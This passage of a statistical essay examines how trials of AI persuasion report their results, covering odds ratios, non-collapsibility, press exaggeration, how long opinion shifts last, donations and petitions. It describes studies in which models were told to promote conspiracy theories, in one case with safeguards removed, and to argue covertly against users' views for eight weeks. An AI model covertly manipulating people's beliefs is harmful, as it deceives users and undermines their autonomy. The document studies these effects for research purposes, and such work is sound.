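If the groups don't differ, Δ is 0 and γ is 50%. In the five-category example, Δ is 18.7 percentage points and γ is 59.4%. Both are easier to compare between trials than a share of untied pairs, because the number of ties depends on how many steps the scale has.

Agresti and Kateri also give formulas for the hidden scale. The right one depends on the distribution that the regression assumes. For the logistic distribution, they use an approximation:

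γ ≈ e^(β/√2) / (1 + e^(β/√2))

Here β, the logarithm of the odds ratio, is 0.594, which gives 60.4%, close to the exact 59.8%. The formula e^β / (1 + e^β), which gives 64.4%, is correct for the hidden scale only in a regression that uses a log-log link and assumes a skewed distribution. Salvi and colleagues did not use that regression.

The difference between the formulas grows with the size of the effect. Agresti and Kateri analyse a mental health study in which 40 people fall into four categories, from "well" to "impaired". The logistic regression gives a coefficient of −1.11 for high socioeconomic status. On the hidden scale, that means a 31.7% chance that a person of high status is more impaired than a person of low status with a similar number of stressful life events. Their approximation gives 31.3%, while OR / (1 + OR) gives 24.8%.

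They argue that doctors would find a statement like "the probability of a better response on the drug is 0.66" more meaningful than an odds ratio of 2.7. This is probably true of readers in general, as long as they know that 0.5 means no difference. Someone who thinks 0 means no difference will read 64.4% as a huge effect, when it is 14.4 points above an even split.

### Why two correct odds ratios can disagree

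The previous section described a trial with two equal groups, where 20% of one group and 80% of the other would agree without persuasion. The odds ratio was 1.812 in each group but 1.47 when we pooled them, because an odds ratio of 1.812 corresponds to fewer percentage points near 0% and 100% than in the middle.

Persuasion raises agreement by 11.2 points in the group that starts at 20% and by 7.9 points in the group that starts at 80%, an average of 9.5 points. If we pool the groups, the baseline is 50%, and an odds ratio of 1.812 would require a rise of 14.4 points. The actual rise of 9.5 points gives an odds ratio of only 1.47.

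This property of odds ratios is called non-collapsibility. The US drug regulator explains it in advice to companies that run clinical trials, the FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). Its example is an invented drug that works equally well, in terms of odds, for patients with and without a certain biomarker:

| Patients | Success with drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio |
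|---|---|---|---|
| With biomarker (half) | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| Without biomarker (half) | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 |

Confounding occurs when the treated and untreated groups differ in some other way that affects the outcome. It cannot explain the change from 8.0 to 4.8, because half of the patients in each group have the biomarker. The FDA notes that non-collapsibility can occur despite randomisation and large samples.

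Risk ratios and differences in percentage points don't have this problem. In the persuasion example, the overall difference of 9.5 points is the average of the differences in the two groups, 11.2 and 7.9. The overall risk ratio of 1.19 lies between the groups' ratios of 1.56 and 1.10. But the overall odds ratio of 1.47 lies below the odds ratio in both groups.

The odds ratio that compares people with the same starting opinion is more useful to a voter who knows her own opinion, while the overall odds ratio is more useful to a campaign that sends the same chatbot to an entire electorate. The FDA therefore recommends that companies specify in advance which of the two they intend to estimate.

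### An overall effect for the debate trial

The 81.2% applies to people with the same first rating. To estimate an overall effect, we can use a method that the FDA describes for yes-or-no outcomes:

1. Fit the regression.
2. Use it to predict each participant's outcome as if everyone had received the treatment, and average the predictions.
3. Do the same as if nobody had received it.
4. Compare the two averages.

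For the debate trial, we can take "finished above 3", or on the opponent's side, as the outcome. Using the working paper's coefficients again, and supposing that a fifth of the participants started at each rating, we get:

| First rating | Above 3 after debating a human | Above 3 after debating personalised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 65.1% |
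| 5 | 64.9% | 77.1% |
| Average | 30.1% | 40.0% |

Personalised GPT-4 would leave about 10 more people in every 100 on its side than a human would. The overall odds ratio is 1.55, so an analyst who ignored first ratings would expect to report about 55% higher odds. The figure adjusted for first ratings is 82%, and both are correct. The overall figure depends on how starting opinions are spread, and it would equal the adjusted one if everyone had started at the same rating.

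Agresti and Tarantola point out that adding a variable to an ordinal regression usually changes the estimated treatment effect, even if the variable is unrelated to the treatment, which wouldn't happen in a linear regression. They cite work showing that the average difference in probability stays roughly stable when researchers add such a variable.

When Salvi and colleagues added six survey answers, such as age and political affiliation, to the regression in their working paper, the increase in odds for personalised GPT-4 fell from about 82% to about 77%. Adding a variable that predicts the outcome tends to push an odds ratio further from 1, so non-collapsibility is unlikely to explain this small fall. Small chance differences between the groups are a more likely cause. The survey answers also predicted final ratings poorly, so non-collapsibility would have little effect here. First ratings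 predict final ratings well, so leaving out first ratings would change the odds ratio much more.

The FDA guidance also cites an international guideline that warns against adjusting for anything measured after random assignment, because the treatment may have affected it. The researchers got the 70.2% figure by adjusting for people's guesses about their opponent, which were measured after assignment.

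Comparing odds ratios between trials is even harder. In the trial with American voters, models instructed to argue a conservative case raised the odds of a conservative answer by a factor of 2.16. It would be a mistake to rank these models against personalised GPT-4 by comparing 2.16 with 1.812, because the trials were designed differently. The trial with American voters had no first ratings to adjust for, and adjusting for them would probably have made its ratio larger. It also compared its models with a neutral conversation or none, whereas personalised GPT-4 was compared with a human who was trying to persuade.

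### How the press reported the result

The 81% and 64.4% figures express the same finding, since 64.4 / 35.6 = 1.81. Many accounts treated them as separate findings or turned them into claims the trial doesn't support.

The confusion began with the press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher. In the opening sentence, Springer Nature wrote that models are more persuasive than humans "64% of the time" when they adapt to personal information, but left out the condition that ties don't count. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* includes the full release. Xalq Qazeti's *ChatGPT shown to be more persuasive than people in online debates* reprinted the sentence, also without the condition.

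GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the untied pairs, and 50% would have meant that it was no more persuasive than a human. Further down, the press release wrongly describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents", and Scimex's own summary rounds this to 64%.

The press release also describes GPT-4 without personal data as "indistinguishable" from humans, which is fair only if it means that the trial couldn't detect a difference in persuasiveness.

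Aliyeva (2025) reports in *GPT-4 neural network provides more convincing answers than humans during dialogue* that GPT-4 was "64% more effective" than humans at responding to arguments and defending its position, "particularly" when it had personal data. The trial measured changes in opinion, not how well anyone defended a position, and the 64.4% applies only to GPT-4 with personal data.

eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* has a headline in which AI "wins" 64% of online arguments, and the article states that GPT-4 outperformed humans in 64% of structured debates. The trial had no judges and declared no winners, and the 64.4% compares people from separate debates.

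eWeek adds that with tailored arguments, the AI was "81% more likely to shift opinions". The 81% is an increase in odds, and among people who started at neutral it corresponds to about 62% more people moving towards GPT-4's side. A reader could also take the sentence to mean that tailoring caused the whole increase, but the comparison was with human opponents.

The headline of Dolan's (2025) article on the news site PsyPost, *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, goes beyond the study's evidence. GPT-4's opponents were ordinary people, so outperforming them is not a superhuman achievement. The later trials with champion debaters are much better evidence of superhuman persuasiveness.

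Journalists overstated the result, and so did Salvi and colleagues, who wrote in the discussion section of their working paper that language models "significantly outperform human participants across every topic and demographic". Plain GPT-4's advantage there was not statistically significant. The regression with demographic variables tested whether some groups agreed more with their opponents in general, not whether GPT-4 beat humans within each group.

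Among people with no initial leaning, an estimated 25 in 100 moved towards their opponent's side when the opponent was GPT-4 and had been given their personal details, compared with 15 in 100 when the opponent was human. The trial was small, and the true difference might be as little as 3 in 100 or as much as 17 in 100.

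## Which effect measures should a trial report?

For most persuasion trials, the clearest main result is the average difference between the groups, in points on the agreement scale, reported with the full distribution of answers in each group. Journalists turned the debate trial's "81.2% higher odds" into claims about how many people GPT-4 persuaded, which would have been harder to do with "0.36 points on a five-point scale". Points also have weaknesses, and other measures are better for some purposes.

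| Measure | What readers learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points on a 0 to 100 scale | How far the average opinion moved | A small shift in everyone and a large shift in a few people give the same average |
| Share who cross to the other side | How many opponents became supporters | It leaves out movement that stops short of the line, and depends on how many people started near it |
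| Odds ratio | How the odds of higher agreement differ between groups | Readers mistake it for a ratio of people |
| Standardised mean difference | How large the shift is compared with the spread of opinions | It grows when participants resemble each other |

### One result in several forms

In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials with expert persuaders, 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the policy after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The same result looks quite different from one measure to the next:

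| Measure | AI compared with the best human group (34%) | AI compared with the worst human group (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares | 14 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Opponents per extra convert | about 7 | about 4 |

All of these figures are correct, so a writer could choose between "14 more converts per 100 opponents" and "nearly three times the odds". The second also makes the AI look more persuasive by comparing it with the human group that did worst. The researchers combined the human groups and estimated a difference of 16.5 percentage points, or one extra convert for every six opponents. Subtracting that from the AI's 48% leaves 31.5% for humans, which gives a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 2.0.

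A modest shift in ratings can convert many opponents if they are already close to the cutoff. This may explain how the AI converted 16.5 more opponents in every 100 when its average lead over the various human groups was only 4.1 to 8.2 points on the rating scale. Suppose that opponents' ratings after talking with a human follow a bell curve with an average of 42 and a standard deviation of 20. About 34% of them are then above 50. If the AI moves everyone 8.7 points further, which was its estimated lead among people with fairly low initial agreement, 51% are above 50, or 17 more converts per 100 opponents.

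If most opponents had started near 0, the same 8.7-point shift would have converted almost none of them. The share who switch sides is a poor measure of a persuader's ability because it depends so much on the audience's initial views.

### From an odds ratio to standard deviations

A standardised mean difference divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the outcome, so that researchers can put trials with different scales side by side. An odds ratio has no average to divide, but a simple formula converts it:

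d = ln(OR) × √3 / π

For personalised GPT-4 in the debate trial, the calculation is 0.594 × 0.551 = 0.33. Converting the ends of the confidence interval the same way gives a range of 0.13 to 0.53.

The formula uses the hidden scale of agreement that the proportional odds model assumes. Personalised GPT-4 moved people by 0.594 units on that scale, and dividing by the standard deviation of a standard logistic distribution (π/√3, or 1.81) gives 0.33. The conversion therefore assumes that hidden agreement follows a logistic distribution with the same spread in both groups. If GPT-4 had persuaded some people and made others more opposed, the spread would differ between the groups and 0.33 would have no clear meaning.

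We can check the conversion against Salvi and colleagues' linear regression, which gave a difference of 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Changes in rating had a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the working paper, so the standardised difference is 0.36 / 1.2 = 0.30, close to the converted value of 0.33. Both figures come from the same debates, so their agreement supports the formula but adds no evidence that GPT-4 is persuasive.

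The result also depends on which standard deviation we divide by. The odds ratio compares people who gave the same first rating, who differ from each other less than people in the whole sample do. The standard deviation of changes also leaves out most of the lasting disagreement between people. If we divided by the standard deviation of everyone's final ratings instead, and those ratings were spread evenly over the five answers, the standard deviation would be 1.41 and the effect would be 0.25. An author who reports a standardised difference should therefore say which standard deviation they used.

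The conspiracy trials by Costello and colleagues show how far the choice of participants can inflate this measure. In their first study, a model that argued against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points out of 100, which they also report as 1.06 standard deviations. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a standard deviation of only 11.4 points. The participants had each picked a theory they were unsure about, so their first ratings clustered near the middle of the scale. In a sample with opinions across the whole scale and a standard deviation of 25, the same 12.1 points would be 0.48 standard deviations. Psychologists often call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the same change in belief would get a different label.

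### The large trials that use points

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated statements on 707 political issues from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

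A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive model the researchers tested without extra training for persuasion, moving people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, Grok-3 by 9.1 and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Talking with a model had more effect than reading a 200-word message from it. The difference was 2.9 points for GPT-4o, which the researchers also report as 41% more persuasive, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points.

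Percentages of an effect can mislead, like percentages of odds. The effect was 10.6 points when the researchers told models to focus on facts and evidence, and 8.3 points when they told models only to be as persuasive as they could. This is a 27% increase in persuasiveness, but a difference of only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. For a weak persuader, a rise of just 1 point, from 1 to 2, would be a 100% increase. Authors who report the percentage should also report both effects in points.

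This trial's large size also helps show whether personal data makes a model more persuasive, a question the debate trial left open. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all the methods tested (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). In the debate trial, after the correction, GPT-4 had 48.7% higher odds with personal data than without. The first effect sounds tiny and the second large, but a standardised difference is useful here because both trials compare models with and without personal data. If ratings in the UK trial had a standard deviation of 25, then 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations. The debate trial's estimate converts to 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. The UK effect lies within that interval, so the trials don't contradict each other. The UK estimate is much more precise, though its models received different information, such as the person's own explanation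 of their view.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran preregistered experiments during the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal and 2025 Polish presidential election campaigns. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports a US effect of nearly four points on a 100-point scale after conversations of about six minutes. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

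The result for Canada and Poland is harder to interpret in news coverage. Particle News' summary, *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*, describes changes in attitudes and voting intentions of "around ten percentage points". A shift in attitudes of 10 points on a 100-point scale might not change anyone's vote, whereas a shift in voting intentions of 10 percentage points means that 10 more people in every 100 support the candidate.

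Researchers add to this confusion by using "percentage points" for different quantities. In both of their papers, Hackenburg and colleagues use the term for points on the rating scale. In the paper on expert persuaders, they also use it for the share of opponents who changed sides and for pennies out of a £1 bonus that participants could give to charity. The 3.5 percentage points that Aldahoul and colleagues report are a difference in the share of answers that matched the model's side. It would be clearer to write "points on the 0 to 100 scale" for ratings and keep "percentage points" for shares.

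### Frontier models against campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with each other and with human campaign videos in two experiments with 19,145 people. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, but the main analysis uses only whether they supported the policy (1) or not (0). The researchers report effects on this outcome in "scale points", although an effect of 0.203 means that support was 20.3 percentage points higher.

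In the first experiment, in August 2025, one group talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Another group watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the same case. Compared with a placebo group, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. The difference of 6.8 points was statistically significant.

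The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between chatbots and videos, but it doesn't show that the models argue better than people. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what anyone can say in a minute.

The chatbots argued against raising the minimum wage and increased opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault made the human video appear as a blank page, so the researchers used the effect of a video in their earlier study, which was 9.7 points. Reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones reduced this estimate to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 7.7 points larger than the video's with reweighting and 3.9 points larger without it. The reweighted estimate also has half the standard error of the original, which is surprising because reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise. The immigration result is better evidence because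 that experiment randomly assigned people to the video or the chatbot.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had no human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The models always argued against the participant's initial view. They moved more people when they argued for a policy than when they argued against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 points when it argued against one. These two figures come from different people, who may not have been equally open to persuasion, so the difference does not show that models are better at arguing for liberal policies.

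The choice of measure can also change how the models rank. In the first experiment, when Chen and colleagues counted people on each side of the minimum wage issue, Grok 4 was ahead of GPT-4.1 by 12.7 to 11.7 points. On the full five-point scale, Grok 4 came last. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but the change in ranking is a good reason to publish both results, as Chen and colleagues did.

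They also found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 UK trials. The instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. The two teams used different outcome measures, but that is unlikely to be the main reason why the results differ, since the instruction helped Claude and Grok in the same experiment. The researchers think its value depends on the model.

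### Why these figures cannot be ranked against 1.81

Odds ratios from different trials are not directly comparable if the trials use different comparison groups. If 40% of Chen and colleagues' placebo group had supported the tuition policy, the chatbots' 20.3-point effect would raise support to 60.3%, an odds ratio of 2.3. This is higher than personalised GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.81, but GPT-4 was compared with human opponents rather than a placebo group. The human video would raise support from 40% to 53.5%, so the chatbots' odds ratio relative to the video would be 1.3, making them appear less persuasive than GPT-4.

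Converting the units doesn't fix this problem, because a placebo, a video and a live opponent are different things to be compared with.

The expert-persuader trials seem to offer a better comparison, since their first human group also consisted of ordinary people. The debate trial's scale runs from 1 to 5, so 0.36 points is 9% of its length, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 3 to 15). In the later trials, the AI's lead over random laypeople was 8.2 points. These figures don't show that GPT-4 was as good as models released two or three years later, because its opponents had three or four minutes to write each argument, and the people it was persuading had to argue against it. Only random assignment within one trial, with the same people, topics and time limits, would show which model is more persuasive.

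### How a meta-analysis pools unlike measures

Hölbling and colleagues combined such results in a meta-analysis, which found an average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans of 0.02 standard deviations. None of the seven studies had reported a standardised difference, so they calculated these differences from published averages, standard deviations and other statistics. Of the 12 estimates, nine came from five-point scales, two from 101-point scales and one from a yes-or-no outcome.

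One trial compared Claude with human persuaders who could earn bonuses, and its yes-or-no outcome was whether a quiz answer matched the persuader's side. Answers matched 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans. The conversion formula puts this difference at about 0.18 standard deviations, which is 4.5 points out of 100 on a policy question where ratings have a standard deviation of 25. A meta-analysis that pools the two kinds of outcome therefore treats 7.6 more matching quiz answers per 100 as the same amount of persuasion as a 4.5-point shift in opinion about a policy. That may be a reasonable convention, but no evidence shows that they are equivalent.

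The studies also measured different things. When a study reported several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour. Two of the estimates came from a study of pro-vaccination messages, where the only available outcome was how effective readers thought the message was. Such ratings can rank messages in the wrong order, as the two-leaflet example showed.

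The effects also vary widely between studies around the average of 0.02. The researchers estimate that chance does not explain 76% of the variation in the results. If all 12 estimates are about equally precise, the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, and the effect in a new study of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3.

Hölbling and colleagues looked for the source of these differences. Neither the type of model, the format nor the subject was significantly associated with the result, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. I would not rely much on this figure, because a regression with that many categories can fit 12 estimates closely by chance. Model and format also overlap almost completely in these studies. Every GPT-3 estimate came from a single message and every Claude estimate from a conversation, so we can't tell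 whether newer models or longer exchanges made the difference.

### When the same average hides different changes

In the first conspiracy study, 1,092 people discussed a theory with a version of GPT-4o that had most of its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. These changes did not differ significantly in size (p = 0.23), so the averages suggest the model was about equally persuasive in both directions.

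Costello and colleagues then examined the distribution of individual changes. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's position, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Promoting a theory led many people to think there might be some truth in it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it more completely. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but they found it again in their fourth study, which used newer models.

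Part of the difference may be due to the limits of the scale, which runs from 0 to 100. People who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and those who start below 40 can't fall that far. First ratings averaged 55. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11.4, about a third of people started too high to rise by 40 points, and only about a tenth started too low to fall by 40. Among people with enough room to move, the shares would be roughly 10% for rises and 18% for falls, a smaller relative gap than between the original 7% and 16%.

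An average can also combine opposite effects. In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information, and belief rose by just 4.6 points on average. In 14.8% of these conversations, the model did not promote the theory and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations, belief must have risen by about 8 points. A developer who saw only the average would underestimate how well the model misleads people when it promotes the theory.

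The models differed even more in the fourth study. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The simple average of the four results, a rise of 11.6 points, doesn't describe any of the models.

Costello and colleagues plot the share of people who moved at least a given number of points towards the model's side. Other trials could do the same, or report the shares for 10, 20 and 40 points. They should also report the control group's shares, because some people will move that far by chance or carelessness. The conspiracy trials had no control group, because earlier studies with the same design had found almost no average change in people who discussed something else. This is a reasonable argument about the average, but it doesn't show how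 many control participants would have moved far in either direction.

### A model results paragraph

The invented trial about cars can serve as a template. Suppose researchers ran it with 1,000 people per group, as in the sample registration, and used an odds ratio as their registered main result. They could first print the answers themselves:

| Rating (5 = strongly for the ban) | Pet chat: before | Pet chat: after | Persuasive conversation: before | Persuasive conversation: after |
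|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 180 | 200 | 126 |
| 2 | 250 | 240 | 230 | 203 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 210 | 190 |
| 4 | 230 | 240 | 230 | 287 |
| 5 | 130 | 140 | 130 | 194 |
| Average rating | 2.86 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 3.22 |

They could then write:

> Participants spent ten minutes either talking with a model that argued for banning cars from the city centre or chatting about pets. In a proportional odds model that adjusted for the first rating, the persuasive conversation multiplied the odds of a higher final rating by 1.77 (95% interval 1.51 to 2.07). For a person who began neutral, this means a 43% chance of ending in favour of the ban (a rating of 4 or 5), compared with 30% after the pet chat. Across all participants, 48.1% ended in favour after the persuasive conversation and 38.0% after the pet chat, an unadjusted difference of 10.1 percentage points (5.8 to 14.4). The average rating on the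 five-point scale was 0.30 points higher after the persuasive conversation, adjusted for the first rating (0.22 to 0.38). Of the people who began opposed, 19.5% ended in favour after the persuasive conversation and 12.0% after the pet chat, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (2.7 to 12.3).

A table of the estimates makes the comparator and the adjustments easy to find:

| Persuasive conversation compared with pet chat | Estimate | 95% interval | Adjusted for |
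|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for a higher rating | 1.77 | 1.51 to 2.07 | First rating |
| Share in favour, all participants | +10.1 percentage points | 5.8 to 14.4 | Nothing |
| Share in favour, people who began opposed | +7.5 percentage points | 2.7 to 12.3 | Nothing |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.30 points | 0.22 to 0.38 | First rating |

A reader who calculates an odds ratio from the raw counts will get about 1.5 instead of the adjusted 1.77, because the counts combine people with different first ratings. The column of adjustments should keep readers from thinking the difference is a mistake. To help future meta-analysts, the researchers can add that 0.30 points is 0.23 standard deviations of the control group's final ratings. Converting the adjusted odds ratio would give 0.31, so they should also state which standard deviation they divided by.

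## Do the measured shifts last, and do they appear outside surveys?

Most of the effects reported so far come from ratings that people gave minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. Voters may talk with a campaign's chatbot weeks before an election, and nobody pays them to do it. A model's influence on a vote therefore also depends on how much of the shift remains by election day, whether people act on it, and how many people choose to have the conversation.

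### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had talked with their AI or expert persuaders to answer the same questions again. Of the 4,055 people in the three attitude studies, 2,782 did so, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. The effects below are in points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control chat:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up | Share remaining |
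|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4), roughly a quarter of its original lead. The estimates are too imprecise to show that persuasion by an AI also lasts longer, as the last column might suggest. If the human effect had also kept 14% of its size, it would be about 1 point and the AI's lead would be about 0.8 points, both within the published intervals.

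Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI's effect held up at least as well as the humans'. That is still informative, because there was some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to fade sooner.

Earlier trials had shorter follow-ups. David Rand, a senior author of the political trials published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2025, told AFP that about half of the effect remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). If the AI's 12.9-point shift had halved every month, about 0.01 points would have been left after ten months, but the follow-up found 1.9. The trials used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of a shift disappears early and a small part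 lasts much longer.

Reductions in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was no smaller two months later. This may be because the model answered the specific evidence each person had given for the theory. Few people would hear that evidence defended again in the following weeks, while someone who has changed her mind about a tax keeps hearing arguments about it in the news. This explanation is a guess, since the trials also differ in how they chose participants and measured the outcome.

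### Who answers the second survey?

A follow-up survey can misestimate the lasting effect if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people talk with an AI. Months later, 200 of them are still 20 points closer to its position and the other 800 have returned to their original opinions, so the true remaining effect is 4 points. The 200 might find the subject more interesting, and 80% of them might answer the follow-up, compared with 50% of the 800. The researchers would then have answers from 160 people whose opinions were still changed and 400 whose opinions were not, and would estimate the effect at 5.7 points. If instead 50% of the 200 and 80% of the 800 answered, the estimate would be 2.7 points.

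This is possible even when the treatment and control groups return at equal rates. In the first case, 56% of the AI group returned, and the estimate would still be 5.7 points if 56% of the control group had returned too.

About 69% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants returned for the follow-up, and the rate did not differ between those who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. The AI's persuasive advantage also held up in two checks. The first was reweighting, which gives more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones. This corrects for measured characteristics, such as age or politics, but not for unmeasured interest in the subject. The second was to calculate bounds for unequal dropout.

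The researchers also recalculated the immediate effects using only the conversations they could follow up. Otherwise, because some participants didn't return, part of the drop might have come from a change in who was answering.

### Were people only being polite?

The remaining 1.9 points are good evidence that the AI changed some opinions, since few people would still be trying to please the researchers months later. The other 11 points of the original 12.9 may have been real changes that wore off, or may have come partly from people giving answers to please the researchers.

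If a shift fades, that doesn't show whether people changed their minds or only gave the answer that seemed to be wanted, because sincere changes of opinion fade too. A follow-up after a day or a week might distinguish the two better, since politeness towards a chat partner should disappear almost at once. But people who recognise the question may still remember which answer the researchers seemed to want.

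### Donations and signatures

Whether an effect lasts matters less when people can act on it immediately. For example, a charity's appeal can raise money even if donors feel less generous after they pay.

In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve.

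People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), so the AI raised them by 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did (11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Among people who gave, the average donation was 12.9 pence higher with the AI. This last difference is harder to interpret because the AI's donors include some people who would have given a canvasser nothing, so the two groups of donors are not comparable.

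About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1. They detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers, and the AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. A small effect could still have remained. If 14% of the AI's original effect had lasted, as with attitudes, the AI group would have given about 3 pence more than the control group. The researchers would probably have missed a difference that small, because the control group started with only 341 people and the original estimate already had a margin of error of 4.7 pence.

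AI conversations don't always increase donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser, and the rest decided alone. Neither kind of advice changed how much participants chose to give.

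The partners in this experiment were advisers rather than fundraisers, which may explain the result. The experiment was also small, with about 140 people per group. If donations had a standard deviation of 30% of the prize, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The experiment could then detect an effect as large as the AI fundraiser's, but not one as small as the canvassers'.

The petition experiments looked at several actions at once. In the first, with 8,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a persuasive model had these effects compared with a neutral chat:

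| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Keeping a donation with the petition's sponsor instead of switching charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Donation from the participant's own bonus | +£0.08 |
| Clicks, out of 100, in a dull task that earned money for the sponsor | +2.3 |

The difference in clicks is no longer significant when a petition about child poverty is excluded. The other results were fairly consistent across petitions. Donations rose by only 8 pence, possibly because the models' task was to get signatures. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised donations by 21 pence with a prompt about giving.

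Effects on support for a petition did not predict effects on signing, and two findings may help explain why. The versions of the treatment that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but they did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15). The models changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

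Someone who already thinks the government should protect trees may never have looked for a petition about it. If a chatbot asks her to sign one and she does, her opinion hasn't changed, so a trial that measures only opinions would record no effect. The analysis of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory and needs to be tested in a new trial, but it fits the old distinction between persuading voters and mobilising them.

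Signing a petition is a real action, but it takes little effort. We can't tell from the experiments whether a chatbot could get people to vaccinate their children or change their vote.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all these trials had the attention of a persuader because researchers paid them to have the conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In this preregistered field experiment, a computer assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

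1. A custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
2. An ordinary chatbot.
3. An ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
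| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The third condition, a single overt conversation, makes the experiment convincing. It moved people about as far as in the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, where chatbots raised support for a tuition policy by 20.3 points. Without this result, a critic could say that the participants were unusually stubborn or that the policy was a bad choice.

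The estimated effect of covert argument is small but not exactly zero. If the three groups were equal in size and ratings before and after correlated at 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, covert argument may have had no effect, or up to a quarter of the effect of the overt conversation.

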